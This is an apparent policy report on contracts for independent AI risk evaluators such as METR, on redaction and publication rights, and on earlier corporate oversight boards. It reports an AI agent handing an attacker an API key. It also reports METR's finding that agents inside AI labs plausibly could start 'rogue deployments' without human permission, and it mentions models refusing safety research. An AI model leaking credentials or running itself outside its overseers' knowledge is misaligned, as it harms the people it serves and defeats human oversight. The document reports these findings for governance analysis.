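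In March a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. A flaw in the app silently switched off the login check. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for the key it used to reach a developer's models, and the agent gave it. Over three weeks the attacker used the key to spend about $600,000 in credits. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive material. METR took so long to notice partly because its own evaluations often produce heavy use and strange errors. The developer had also given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it, and the key had no spending limit.

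In May a group that seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, began searching METR's systems for weaknesses and trying to trick its staff. During the same period METR accidentally exposed a tool for searching its database, and a bug in the tool could have revealed unpublished test data. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but it included some material from restricted models. METR took the tool offline when it learned of the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. The attackers probed the tool but apparently did not find the bug. An independent security researcher found it and told METR, which paid a reward.

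METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public websites from its internal systems and begun monitoring for unusual use of its keys. To its credit, it also published an account of the incidents, which other evaluators can learn from. Even so, developers can reasonably cite the incidents when they refuse to let reviewers take sensitive data away. METR had a SOC 2 Type I certificate, but that type covers the design of controls at one point in time and does not test whether they work over a period.

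The contract can set different rules for different material. METR treats training methods, model designs, release dates and internal incidents as the most sensitive information it receives from companies. The contract could let reviewers read such material only on the developer's machines, but let them take away test results for a released model. This would also help reviewers check that the evidence is complete, because a developer may let them search far more material if they cannot take copies away. However, the developer can record every search made on its machines, so the contract should bar the teams under review from seeing those records. It should also require each side to tell the other promptly about a security breach.

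The Huawei centre shows that a government and a company can both set conditions for the same building. When the centre moved in 2018, British security officials had to be satisfied that the new premises were secure, and Huawei had to accredit the premises as fit to hold all its source code.

### Reviewers who work with rival companies

An evaluator can hold confidential information from several competing developers at once. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that, for its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had private information about how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each used their models internally.

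METR's rules forbid staff to use private information when commenting on developers. They may point out that a company's published safety policy lacks a particular element. Outside official statements, they should avoid remarks such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". If the speaker had tested unreleased models, every company would learn from such a remark how far its rivals had got.

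Separate teams for rival companies offer more protection, though they are expensive for an organisation of METR's size. Staff may also leave to work for a developer whose rival they have reviewed. An evaluator in California, where many of the companies are based, usually can't prevent this, because the state generally does not enforce agreements that ban employees from joining a competitor. It can still enforce a confidentiality agreement, and it can keep someone who has recently studied one company's training methods off a review of its rival.

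The Huawei centre avoided most of the risk of passing secrets between rivals because it examined only one manufacturer's products. A similar centre for each AI developer would also reduce that risk, but its staff would depend on a single company for their work and could not compare its safeguards with those of other companies. METR was able to assess four developers together because it worked with all of them.

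Tight secrecy can also make a review less accurate. At the start of the 2025 review, Anthropic shared its draft with only a small team at METR, which could not discuss it with most colleagues. METR could later bring in the rest of its core staff. A mandate could guarantee at least one more reader from the start who is free to question the team's conclusions. This reader would be bound by the same confidentiality rules but would not have worked with the developer during the review.

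## Agreeing who decides what is published

An extra reader can catch a reviewer's mistakes before publication, but what the public learns depends on other clauses in the contract. Even a developer that grants generous access can use those clauses to keep most of the evidence private.

### How a developer can control a report

A right of prior approval gives the developer the most control, because nothing is published until the company agrees. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text. A company with this right may never have to forbid anything, because a reviewer who knows that its lawyers will read every sentence will be tempted to leave out contentious ones before anyone else sees the draft.

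Under a redaction right, the reviewer writes the report and its conclusions, and the developer may remove certain information. The wording of the right matters a great deal. If the developer may remove only trade secrets, the reviewer can argue that a particular fact isn't one. If it may remove any non-public information, it can remove almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, and the reviewer may have to publish a conclusion with few of the reasons for it.

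Delaying publication can make a text much less useful even if nothing in it changes, because a warning about a model helps less once the model has been on sale for a month. The EU's code of practice normally allows 30 business days, or about six weeks. If a company starts improving its models twice as fast, they will improve as much in those six weeks as they used to in twelve.

A developer can also limit the topics an inquiry covers. Readers are less likely to notice this than a redaction, because no blacked-out line marks what is missing. When OpenAI kept training and remedies out of METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, readers could tell only because OpenAI let METR publish the inquiry's scope.

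Finally, the contract may let a company leave a review and stop the reviewer from disclosing that it left. Suppose five companies join a joint assessment and the one with the worst results withdraws. A report on the other four will make the industry look safer than it is, even if everything in the report is true.

A developer can keep evidence from the public without using any of these rights, by leaving it out of its risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which dealt with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had no redactions to comment on. But METR had also read a confidential supplement, which included an internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was accelerating its research. METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out of the report.

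### Reasons for secrecy and for openness

Everybody in these negotiations accepts that some findings could help criminals, such as an exact explanation of how to get past a safeguard. The danger often ends when the developer fixes the fault, so delaying publication is usually better than permanently redacting the finding. Permanent redaction may be better if the finding is a method for getting weapons advice from a model, because the same method may work on other models that nobody has fixed.

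Trade secrets are harder to deal with because they may stay valuable for years. A developer that has spent heavily on a training method does not want another organisation's safety report to reveal it, particularly if the developer is about to sell shares at a price that depends on a lead over its competitors.

Developers also argue that publishing their secrets would be dangerous because it would help rivals move faster. If Amodei is right that the industry is moving too quickly, a report explaining how Anthropic speeds up its research could make the problem worse. But a company that cared only about its lead would remove the same passages, so outsiders can't tell which motive is behind a removal. It is more practical to ask whether a passage would help a competitor, which someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the company could judge.

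Deciding what to publish is difficult because the facts that matter for oversight are often commercially sensitive too. To find out whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, a reviewer needs to know how quickly the company's unreleased models are improving and why. That information would also be very valuable to a competitor. The result of a test for a dangerous skill is easier to report, because the reviewer can usually publish it without explaining how the developer trained the model.

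Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, though she accepts that redactions make complete openness impossible. She thinks readers will generally have to trust that an evaluator is not lying about what it saw, but should not also have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Publication also affects whether anyone can repeat the work. When Anthropic gave METR staff access, Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a report leaves out the data and the method, a second team cannot repeat the test without negotiating its own access to the company.

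### The October negotiations and the published terms

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said its assessors should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Reuters relied on unnamed people, two of them familiar with the discussions, and the talks were changing quickly, so the report is better evidence of what the companies asked for than of what they obtained.

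The companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take proprietary information to rivals. One of Reuters' sources said the two sides had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work. That might prevent some leaks, but it would make interviews much less useful, because few employees would criticise their managers in front of a colleague sent to watch. Another idea was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if this rule survived the talks, it can apply only to individual staff, not whole organisations.

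A third person, who knew about past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that the same information can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions. Experts also warned that, without agreed standards or a law, the companies could dictate how outsiders examine them.

METR described its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. It may accept redactions, but it wants to be free to tell readers whether the developer made any and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. Anthropic announced its terms the next day, and OpenAI announced its own in mid-November. A dash in the table marks a point that remains unclear.

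| | Anthropic with METR | Anthropic with its other evaluators | OpenAI with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire | METR's own principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff admitted | Six | — | Six from Apollo Research; — for the others | — |
| Scope | Risk assessments, including reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Accenture: attacks on models, alignment and safeguards | A separate agreed task for each assessor | METR's risk assessments of any developer |
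| Access | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's own risk assessors; company hardware and workspace | Less than METR has | Depends on the task; assessors need approval to speak freely with an employee | — |
| Redaction | Narrow redactions, with no veto over the report | More limited rights to publish than METR has | OpenAI may remove confidential information | Possible, if METR can say that it happened |
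| Delay | — | — | OpenAI may request one | — |
| Right to disclose redactions | Yes, and whether findings depended on them | — | — | Yes, and whether findings depended on them |

METR has the strongest position of any evaluator in the table. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks of building its models.

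Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker publication rights than METR. SecureBio studies biological threats, so there is good reason to keep some of its results private. Accenture, however, also sells services built on Claude, which gives it a commercial interest in favorable results. Its evaluations therefore need to be more open than METR's, but may be less open under these terms.

OpenAI's assessors can publish independently, but their tasks are narrower. A developer's right to request a delay is formally weaker than a right to impose one, but an assessor that hopes for another contract may treat the request as an order. A time limit would help, because the assessor could then agree to a short delay without having to refuse a long one.

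The Anthropic agreement also leaves unclear what counts as a narrow redaction. METR's reports of 5 November 2026 state that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in them. METR had started that work in August, two months before Anthropic announced its terms, so an earlier contract may have applied. If not, "narrow" describes how Anthropic intends to use its right to redact, and the contract itself would allow much broader redactions.

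Anyone drafting a new agreement should fill in every row of the table before the work begins. If the contract doesn't cover delays to publication, the two sides will have to settle the matter when a damaging report is ready, which is when they are least likely to agree.

### METR's tests for a redaction

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, shows how a reviewer can judge redactions without revealing what they hide. METR assessed the five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 on four points:

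- **Scope:** what kind of information Anthropic removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reason that Anthropic gave publicly.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between Anthropic's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether the missing passages mattered to any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

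Anthropic said it had made four of the redactions to protect intellectual property. METR found this generally appropriate, but noted that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic had removed the fifth passage for public safety, and METR thought the label should also have mentioned operational security. METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree and added little to the public's understanding of the risk, although some information from one passage could have been published with little harm.

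None of this embarrassed Anthropic much, but readers learned something they could not have found out for themselves. The test of materiality is especially useful because a fully justified redaction can still weaken a report. If a conclusion depends on a real trade secret, the company may be right to remove the secret, but readers then have good reason to be less confident in what is left. This was barely an issue in March, because the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions.

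The four tests applied only to passages that Anthropic had removed from its own report. METR also learned a good deal from private correspondence, and it did not review whether Anthropic should have published that information. Some of it changed METR's opinion. METR had at first found a significant lack of information about whether training rewarded a model for seeking power, but it reduced this to a minor issue after Anthropic shared more results. METR could give readers some of the reasons for this change. An automated scan had failed on 4% of the training environments, and Anthropic's staff had then done a basic check of those by hand.

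Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did, and METR wanted to know why before treating this as good news. Anthropic explained the cause privately, and METR withdrew its objection. The published review does not give the explanation, so readers cannot judge whether it should have satisfied METR.

Two months later, METR (2026) found a good way to handle corrections. It had reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one.

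Anthropic was expected to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review accounting for the changes. METR published both reviews, recommended the original to readers and explained the differences in an appendix. If the contract had allowed only a review of the corrected report, readers might never have heard about the miscount. An agreement can protect this practice with one sentence that lets the reviewer publish its first findings along with the company's corrections.

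### What four companies let METR disclose

For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR had the harder task of finding terms that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would all accept. METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that text, but METR sent them a draft one week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response, to correct details or add information.

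METR considered this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. The companies could no longer rewrite its conclusions, but they could still remove or anonymise the facts that supported them. METR told readers about these redactions only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it did not note the removal of several interesting details. It acknowledged that deciding which redactions to mention was subjective.

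Until a company had approved the use of its information, it could also withdraw for any reason, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part. Readers who see four companies named in a report therefore can't tell from the list whether a fifth withdrew. The rule also affects the companies that stay, because METR knows throughout the process that any of them can leave if it dislikes the direction of the work.

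METR acknowledged that this affected its judgement. It wrote that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, that it offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and that it set a fairly high bar for challenging a redaction. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

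Leaving out a weak claim is ordinary editing. Avoiding comparisons was a bigger concession, because customers and regulators would want to know which of the four companies had the worst safeguards, and a company publicly ranked last would have a strong reason to improve. But at least one of the four might have refused to take part if METR had insisted on comparing them, and METR would then have had less to report.

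Despite the restraint, METR published an alarming conclusion about the group. It found that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such deployments very hard to stop. It stood by these findings but acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies firmly to account.

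METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026 and wanted clearer standards for what companies disclose. It could make the modest change of announcing the participants at the start. A company could still leave without giving a reason, but people would notice. This would probably deter some companies from joining, so METR would have to choose between having more participants and letting readers see who dropped out.

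### The assessment of Anthropic in November 2026

The conflict between trade secrets and evidence of risk was sharpest in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters because AI systems' abilities could grow faster than anyone can test them if they do more of the work of building their successors.

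*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more than it had expected. METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 times or three times the old one.

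Part of the evidence is an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, but it allowed only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

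METR also estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. METR called this figure subjective and substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer.

Anthropic let METR publish these important conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some of the redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

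Readers therefore know roughly how large the gap is, which they would not have known under the rules of the *Frontier Risk Report*. They still can't check how METR weighed the hidden evidence. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different answer. Readers have to trust METR on the kind of scientific judgement that Cotra wants them to be able to make for themselves. METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

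That trust may matter most for the claim about causes. The hidden evidence seems to have done little to narrow the estimate of the overall speed-up. METR's informal range, 1.3 to 3, is hardly narrower than the range of 1.1 to 2.9 that came from the index under different assumptions, though the two do not measure quite the same thing. Outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to choose between the explanations, yet they need the 80% figure to judge whether AI is beginning to build its own successors.

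The evidence that was published could also mislead readers. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone can write code 12 times faster and still wait just as long for a training run, or spend the time saved on experiments that lead nowhere. A vivid number like this is easy to publish because it reveals no secrets, but it does little to answer METR's question.

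The assessment found a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

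Anthropic's public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but it gave readers a firmer impression than the private report justified. Only someone who had read both could point this out. METR was able to publish the comparison, which also counts in Anthropic's favour. If the company had used its redaction right to avoid embarrassment, this would have been an obvious passage to remove.

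The correction came about three months after the original statement. Brinsa argues that such gaps become more serious as AI speeds up research, because a company may already be using one model to build the next while the public is still discussing the one before it. A model that Anthropic never releases may have no public date. METR found it useful to know when each model had become available to most of the company's employees, because this put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

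### Anthropic's explanation and Parliament's request

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

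METR recorded this reason without endorsing it. That is a step back from March, when it said publicly whether it agreed with the justification for each redaction. In March, though, Anthropic had edited its own report, while in November it was removing material from METR's. A reviewer needs the right to comment even more when the developer is redacting the reviewer's report. The contract could let the reviewer state whether it thinks the reason for each important redaction is sound, without describing what was removed.

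The contract could also make redactions expire. Details that would help a rival in November 2026 may be worthless two model generations later, when rivals have found the same method or a better one. After a year, METR and Anthropic could review the table of withheld evidence, and Anthropic would have to give a new reason for anything it still wanted to keep secret. Evidence released then would come too late to affect decisions about the current models, but it would let outsiders check whether METR's judgement had been good.

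On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic asking for the full report and the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. She wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made its work hard for others to verify. She called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

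Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but said that Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December. He also argued that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI companies put competition with one another ahead of public safety.

Byrne is right that Anthropic's reason applies to publishing the report and does not settle whether a few people outside the company could read it. METR's staff have already read it. But Anthropic has some grounds for caution about showing it to Byrne's committee. In 2018 another Commons committee obtained internal Facebook documents that a court in California had sealed, and published them. Anthropic may also doubt that members of a general business committee could judge the technical evidence without showing it to advisers.

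Britain's AI Security Institute would be a more natural choice because it already tests Anthropic's models and has staff who could follow the argument. It could read the full assessment and tell the committee whether the hidden evidence supports METR's conclusions and whether the redactions were reasonable. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to show regulators their unredacted audits, and Anthropic could voluntarily agree to something similar. Commons committees can formally demand documents, but they can do little to enforce a demand against a company based abroad.

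## Company-appointed boards that clashed with their companies

DeepMind's health reviewers could publish whatever they liked, but this did not protect their panel, which ended when Google reorganised the business they were reviewing. Google, Axon and Facebook also appointed outside panels between 2018 and 2020, and each panel later came into conflict with its company or the company's staff. OpenAI's board, which dismissed the company's chief executive in November 2023, was by contrast the company's own governing body rather than an outside panel.

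| Body | Members | Powers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Health's reviewers | Nine in 2017 | Inspect and publish | Ended after the unit's move to Google in 2018 |
| Google's advisory council | Eight | Advise | Dissolved after nine days in 2019 |
| Axon's AI ethics board | 12 or 13 | Advise | Nine members resigned in 2022 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | 20 in July 2026 | Rule on individual posts, advise on policy | Still working, with less money |
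| OpenAI's directors | Six in November 2023 | Dismiss the chief executive | Most left after he returned |

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

DeepMind, the British AI company that Google bought in 2014, launched a health division in February 2016. It also announced a panel of outside reviewers who would examine the division's work with the National Health Service (NHS) and report every year. The division's best-known product was Streams, an app that alerted hospital staff to signs of kidney injury.

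In its first report, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) listed nine members, including Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal *The Lancet*, and Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament who chaired the panel. DeepMind chose the members, and Suleyman and King (2017) said in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that the company had wanted people "who could be angry and critical" and had given them full access to its work.

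DeepMind Health gave its Independent Review Panel unusually generous terms. Hetan Shah, who then ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that the panel had unfettered access, its own budget and no non-disclosure agreements. By comparison, METR's current agreement with Anthropic lets the company redact METR's reports. The panel's second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) linked to DeepMind's agreements with four hospital trusts and to a specialist firm's review of how people used Streams, so readers could check some of the evidence themselves.

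The hardest questions concerned patients' data and DeepMind's ties to Google. In July 2017 Britain's privacy regulator found that the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had broken the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients under a 2015 arrangement, made before the panel existed. In June 2018 the reviewers asked DeepMind to explain how it intended to make money from health care (BloombergQuint, *Alphabet's DeepMind Should Clarify Profit Model, Panel Says*, 2018). The exchange was polite, and King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

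Five months later, DeepMind announced that Streams and its team would move to Google Health, according to Royal Free London. DeepMind had earlier promised never to connect patients' data to Google's products or accounts, so the move raised the kind of question the reviewers had been asking. But the panel did not move with the team, and the reviewers lost their role just as the answer became important.

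The panel's written pledge came from DeepMind Health, so it offered little protection once the company had moved the division's work elsewhere. A better clause would have bound any successor to the same terms. It could also have let the reviewers examine the transfer and publish a last report before it took effect. Google could still have closed the panel afterwards, but patients and hospitals would have known what the reviewers thought of the move.

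### Google's advisory council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) presented the council as an addition to the internal system for applying the company's AI Principles, a 2018 ethical charter. The eight members were to meet four times in 2019 and advise Google on questions such as facial recognition and biased algorithms. Google did not announce a budget for them or a right to see internal documents.

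The dispute was about who sat on the council. TIME reported that within a week one person had declined the invitation and staff had petitioned against another. In the petition, more than 2,000 employees asked Google to remove Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her views on transgender people and immigrants.

There was a case for appointing James, since Google's products affect people of every political opinion and a council whose members all agreed with Google's staff would have shared the staff's blind spots. But the staff's objection was also reasonable, because the council was supposed to advise on fairness in AI, and James had campaigned against legal protections for some of the people most likely to be affected.

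On 4 April Google ended the council, saying that it "can't function as we wanted" in the current environment. It had not met once.

A clause on appointments might have helped. Google could have published its criteria, heard objections to the nominees before announcing them, and agreed on a way to replace one member without dissolving the whole council. The council would still have been fragile, because it had no money or powers of its own, nobody yet relied on its advice, and Google gave up very little by closing it.

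### Axon's AI ethics board

Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police. In 2018 it set up a board of outside experts to advise it on products that use AI, and committed to consulting them. The Markup (2023) describes the board as a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials, while Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives the number as 13.

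The board had some early success in 2019, when it advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras and Axon agreed not to. Axon also showed the board at least some plans early. The board spent more than a year considering Project ION, a proposed trial of drones armed with Tasers, and in the spring of 2022 a majority of its members recommended against it. Money does not seem to have played a part in the dispute that followed.

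On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon would install the drones in schools and other likely targets and surround those places with live-streaming cameras. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use. Before the announcement, its members had pleaded with Axon to pull back, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), and many of them thought the company was "trading on the tragedy".

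Smith argued that the drones could save lives and that the public should be able to discuss the idea. He compared the drones to fire sprinklers. Smith was open about what he wanted to build and was free to reject the board's advice, but Axon had promised to ask for it. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) quotes the members' complaint that Axon had "bypassed" this commitment. The trial they had rejected was also much more limited than the plan Smith announced.

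Axon paused the project, and nine members resigned on 6 June. They wrote in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined because they believed they could influence the company, and that for a time they had. Their departure drew attention to the drones but removed most of Axon's outside critics from the board. In 2023 Axon bought a company that made drones for the military.

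Two additions to the mandate might have changed the result. Axon could have agreed to consult the board again whenever it proposed a new use for a product the board had already examined. It could also have agreed not to announce anything until 30 days after receiving the board's advice, and to publish its reasons first if it rejected that advice. Smith could still have gone ahead, but he could not have made the announcement nine days after a massacre, and the members would have had an alternative to resigning.

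### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, the company now called Meta, named the first members of its Oversight Board in May 2020. Users can appeal to the board when Meta removes a post or leaves one up, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Oversight Board (2026) describes its decisions on individual content as binding. It also makes policy recommendations, which Meta must answer but may reject. Meta can also request a policy advisory opinion, a longer study of a difficult policy. Broxmeyer (2021), writing for the company in *Oversight Board Selects First Policy Advisory Opinion Request to Review*, explained that these opinions are not binding either.

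The board's binding power therefore covers a tiny part of what Meta does. Facebook's *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) says that the company reviews billions of pieces of content every day. The board decides a small number of cases a year, and Meta loses almost nothing by restoring one post. The board can only advise on the rules and software that Meta uses to handle all the other posts.

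The board's charter requires Meta to provide the information the board reasonably needs for a decision, within the limits of the law and users' privacy. In practice, the board sends questions to the company and waits for answers; it cannot search Meta's systems.

Meta funds the board through a trust, into which it put $130 million in 2019. It promised another $150 million in 2022. In 2024 it committed at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Quartz (2026). The trust is irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back what it has paid. This protects the board from sudden punishment for an unwelcome ruling, but it does not oblige Meta to pay more when the money runs out.

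#### The cross-check programme

The most serious dispute over information concerned cross-check, a programme that gave posts by celebrities, politicians and other prominent users an extra review before Meta removed them. The board first asked about it while considering Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Facebook said the programme affected only a small number of decisions.

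In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that cross-check covered millions of accounts, citing documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen. On 28 September Facebook announced that it would ask the board for a policy advisory opinion on the programme. In a report on 21 October the board accepted the request and said that Facebook had sometimes failed to provide relevant information and at other times had provided incomplete information. It accused the company of not being "fully forthcoming", a phrase that Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* repeats. The board had asked Facebook about cross-check months before the leak but had no means of verifying the answer.

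Facebook agreed to share documents related to the newspaper's reporting, and the Oversight Board published its opinion in December 2022. The board found that Meta had designed the programme more to protect its business interests than human rights. It also disclosed that Meta took more than five days on average to decide whether to act on a post by a user on the cross-check lists, and that the post stayed visible in the meantime. Meta agreed to adopt 26 of the 32 recommendations in full or in part.

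This was an achievement, and Engadget called the opinion the most detailed look at the programme up to that time. But it took about fourteen months and depended on a leak. If the charter had let the board question the engineers who ran cross-check, instead of going through a team that Facebook had assigned to answer it, the board might have learned the programme's size before the Trump ruling. The charter could also have let the board draw an adverse inference from incomplete answers.

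#### The policy changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would relax its rules on hateful speech and, in the United States, replace professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write. These were among the largest changes to its content policies since the Oversight Board began work, and Meta did not consult the board about them, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board tells Meta expanding Community Notes outside of US*. In April the board criticised the company for making the changes hastily.

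Meta did not break any promise to the board by adopting Community Notes without seeking its views, since Meta chooses when to request a policy opinion. It later asked the board how to introduce the feature in other countries. In a reply of about 15,000 words, the board warned of "significant human rights risks" and advised Meta to withhold the feature from countries in conflict or with deep political divisions.

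Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, called the board "an industry-leading model of independent oversight" and counted 326 recommendations to which the company had responded, including those it rejected. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly in 2026, planned further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop funding it after that. Carozza, one of the board's chairs, announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the board's operations were secure through 2028. He did not disclose the amount of additional funding, and Quartz noted that Meta had transferred only part of the money for the final year.

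The evidence does not prove that Meta cut the funding because of the board's criticism. Platformer also mentions budget pressures and changing priorities. But a board that has to negotiate for its survival every few years has a reason to be careful about what it says. Meta could have avoided this by agreeing to always keep several years of funding in the trust, so that a decision to stop paying would take effect long after the dispute that provoked it. A separate clause could have required Meta to consult the board before any major policy change, with an exception for emergencies and a review afterwards.

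### Should AI developers copy Meta's board?

Several members of Meta's board, most prominently Suzanne Nossel, think that AI developers can learn from it. In *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, September 2026), she drew on her experience as a member to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title refers to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Meta similarly bound itself in advance when it gave up the right to overrule the board's decisions on individual posts before it knew which posts would be in dispute. It did not bind itself on policy, so in January 2025 it was free to set policy as it chose.

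Anthropic has published what it calls a constitution for Claude, a document of about 80 pages on how the model should behave. In *Claude’s Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Nossel called it "simultaneously heartening, earnest and deeply alarming". She wants it to include rights for Claude's users and wants somebody outside Anthropic to oversee it. Users who think Claude has broken its constitution currently have no outside body to appeal to.

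In Tech Policy Press, two of Nossel's colleagues, Kenji Yoshino and Ronaldo Lemos, proposed a body to fill this gap. It would decide specific questions, publish its reasons and judge each company against the values that company had announced. According to *Is Meta's Oversight Board a Model for AI Governance?* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026), Yoshino and Lemos also want independent, representative members who apply standards from outside the company. The Oversight Board addressed the subject on 1 October in an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

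These writers know better than almost anyone how such a body works day to day, but they also have an interest in the answer. Quartz reports that the board has discussed expanding its work to other organisations, and AI developers would be obvious new clients if Meta stopped funding it.

Critics objected to the design of Facebook's Oversight Board before it had decided any cases. In July 2020 a coalition of campaign groups urged the board's American members to resign unless Facebook gave them the power to act quickly on voter suppression and climate denial, according to Accountable Tech's *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter Urging Facebook Oversight Board Members* (2020). The coalition complained that the board lent Facebook respectability but had no authority over the company's most harmful conduct. The events of January 2025 strengthen that complaint, although users whose posts the board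 restored did benefit.

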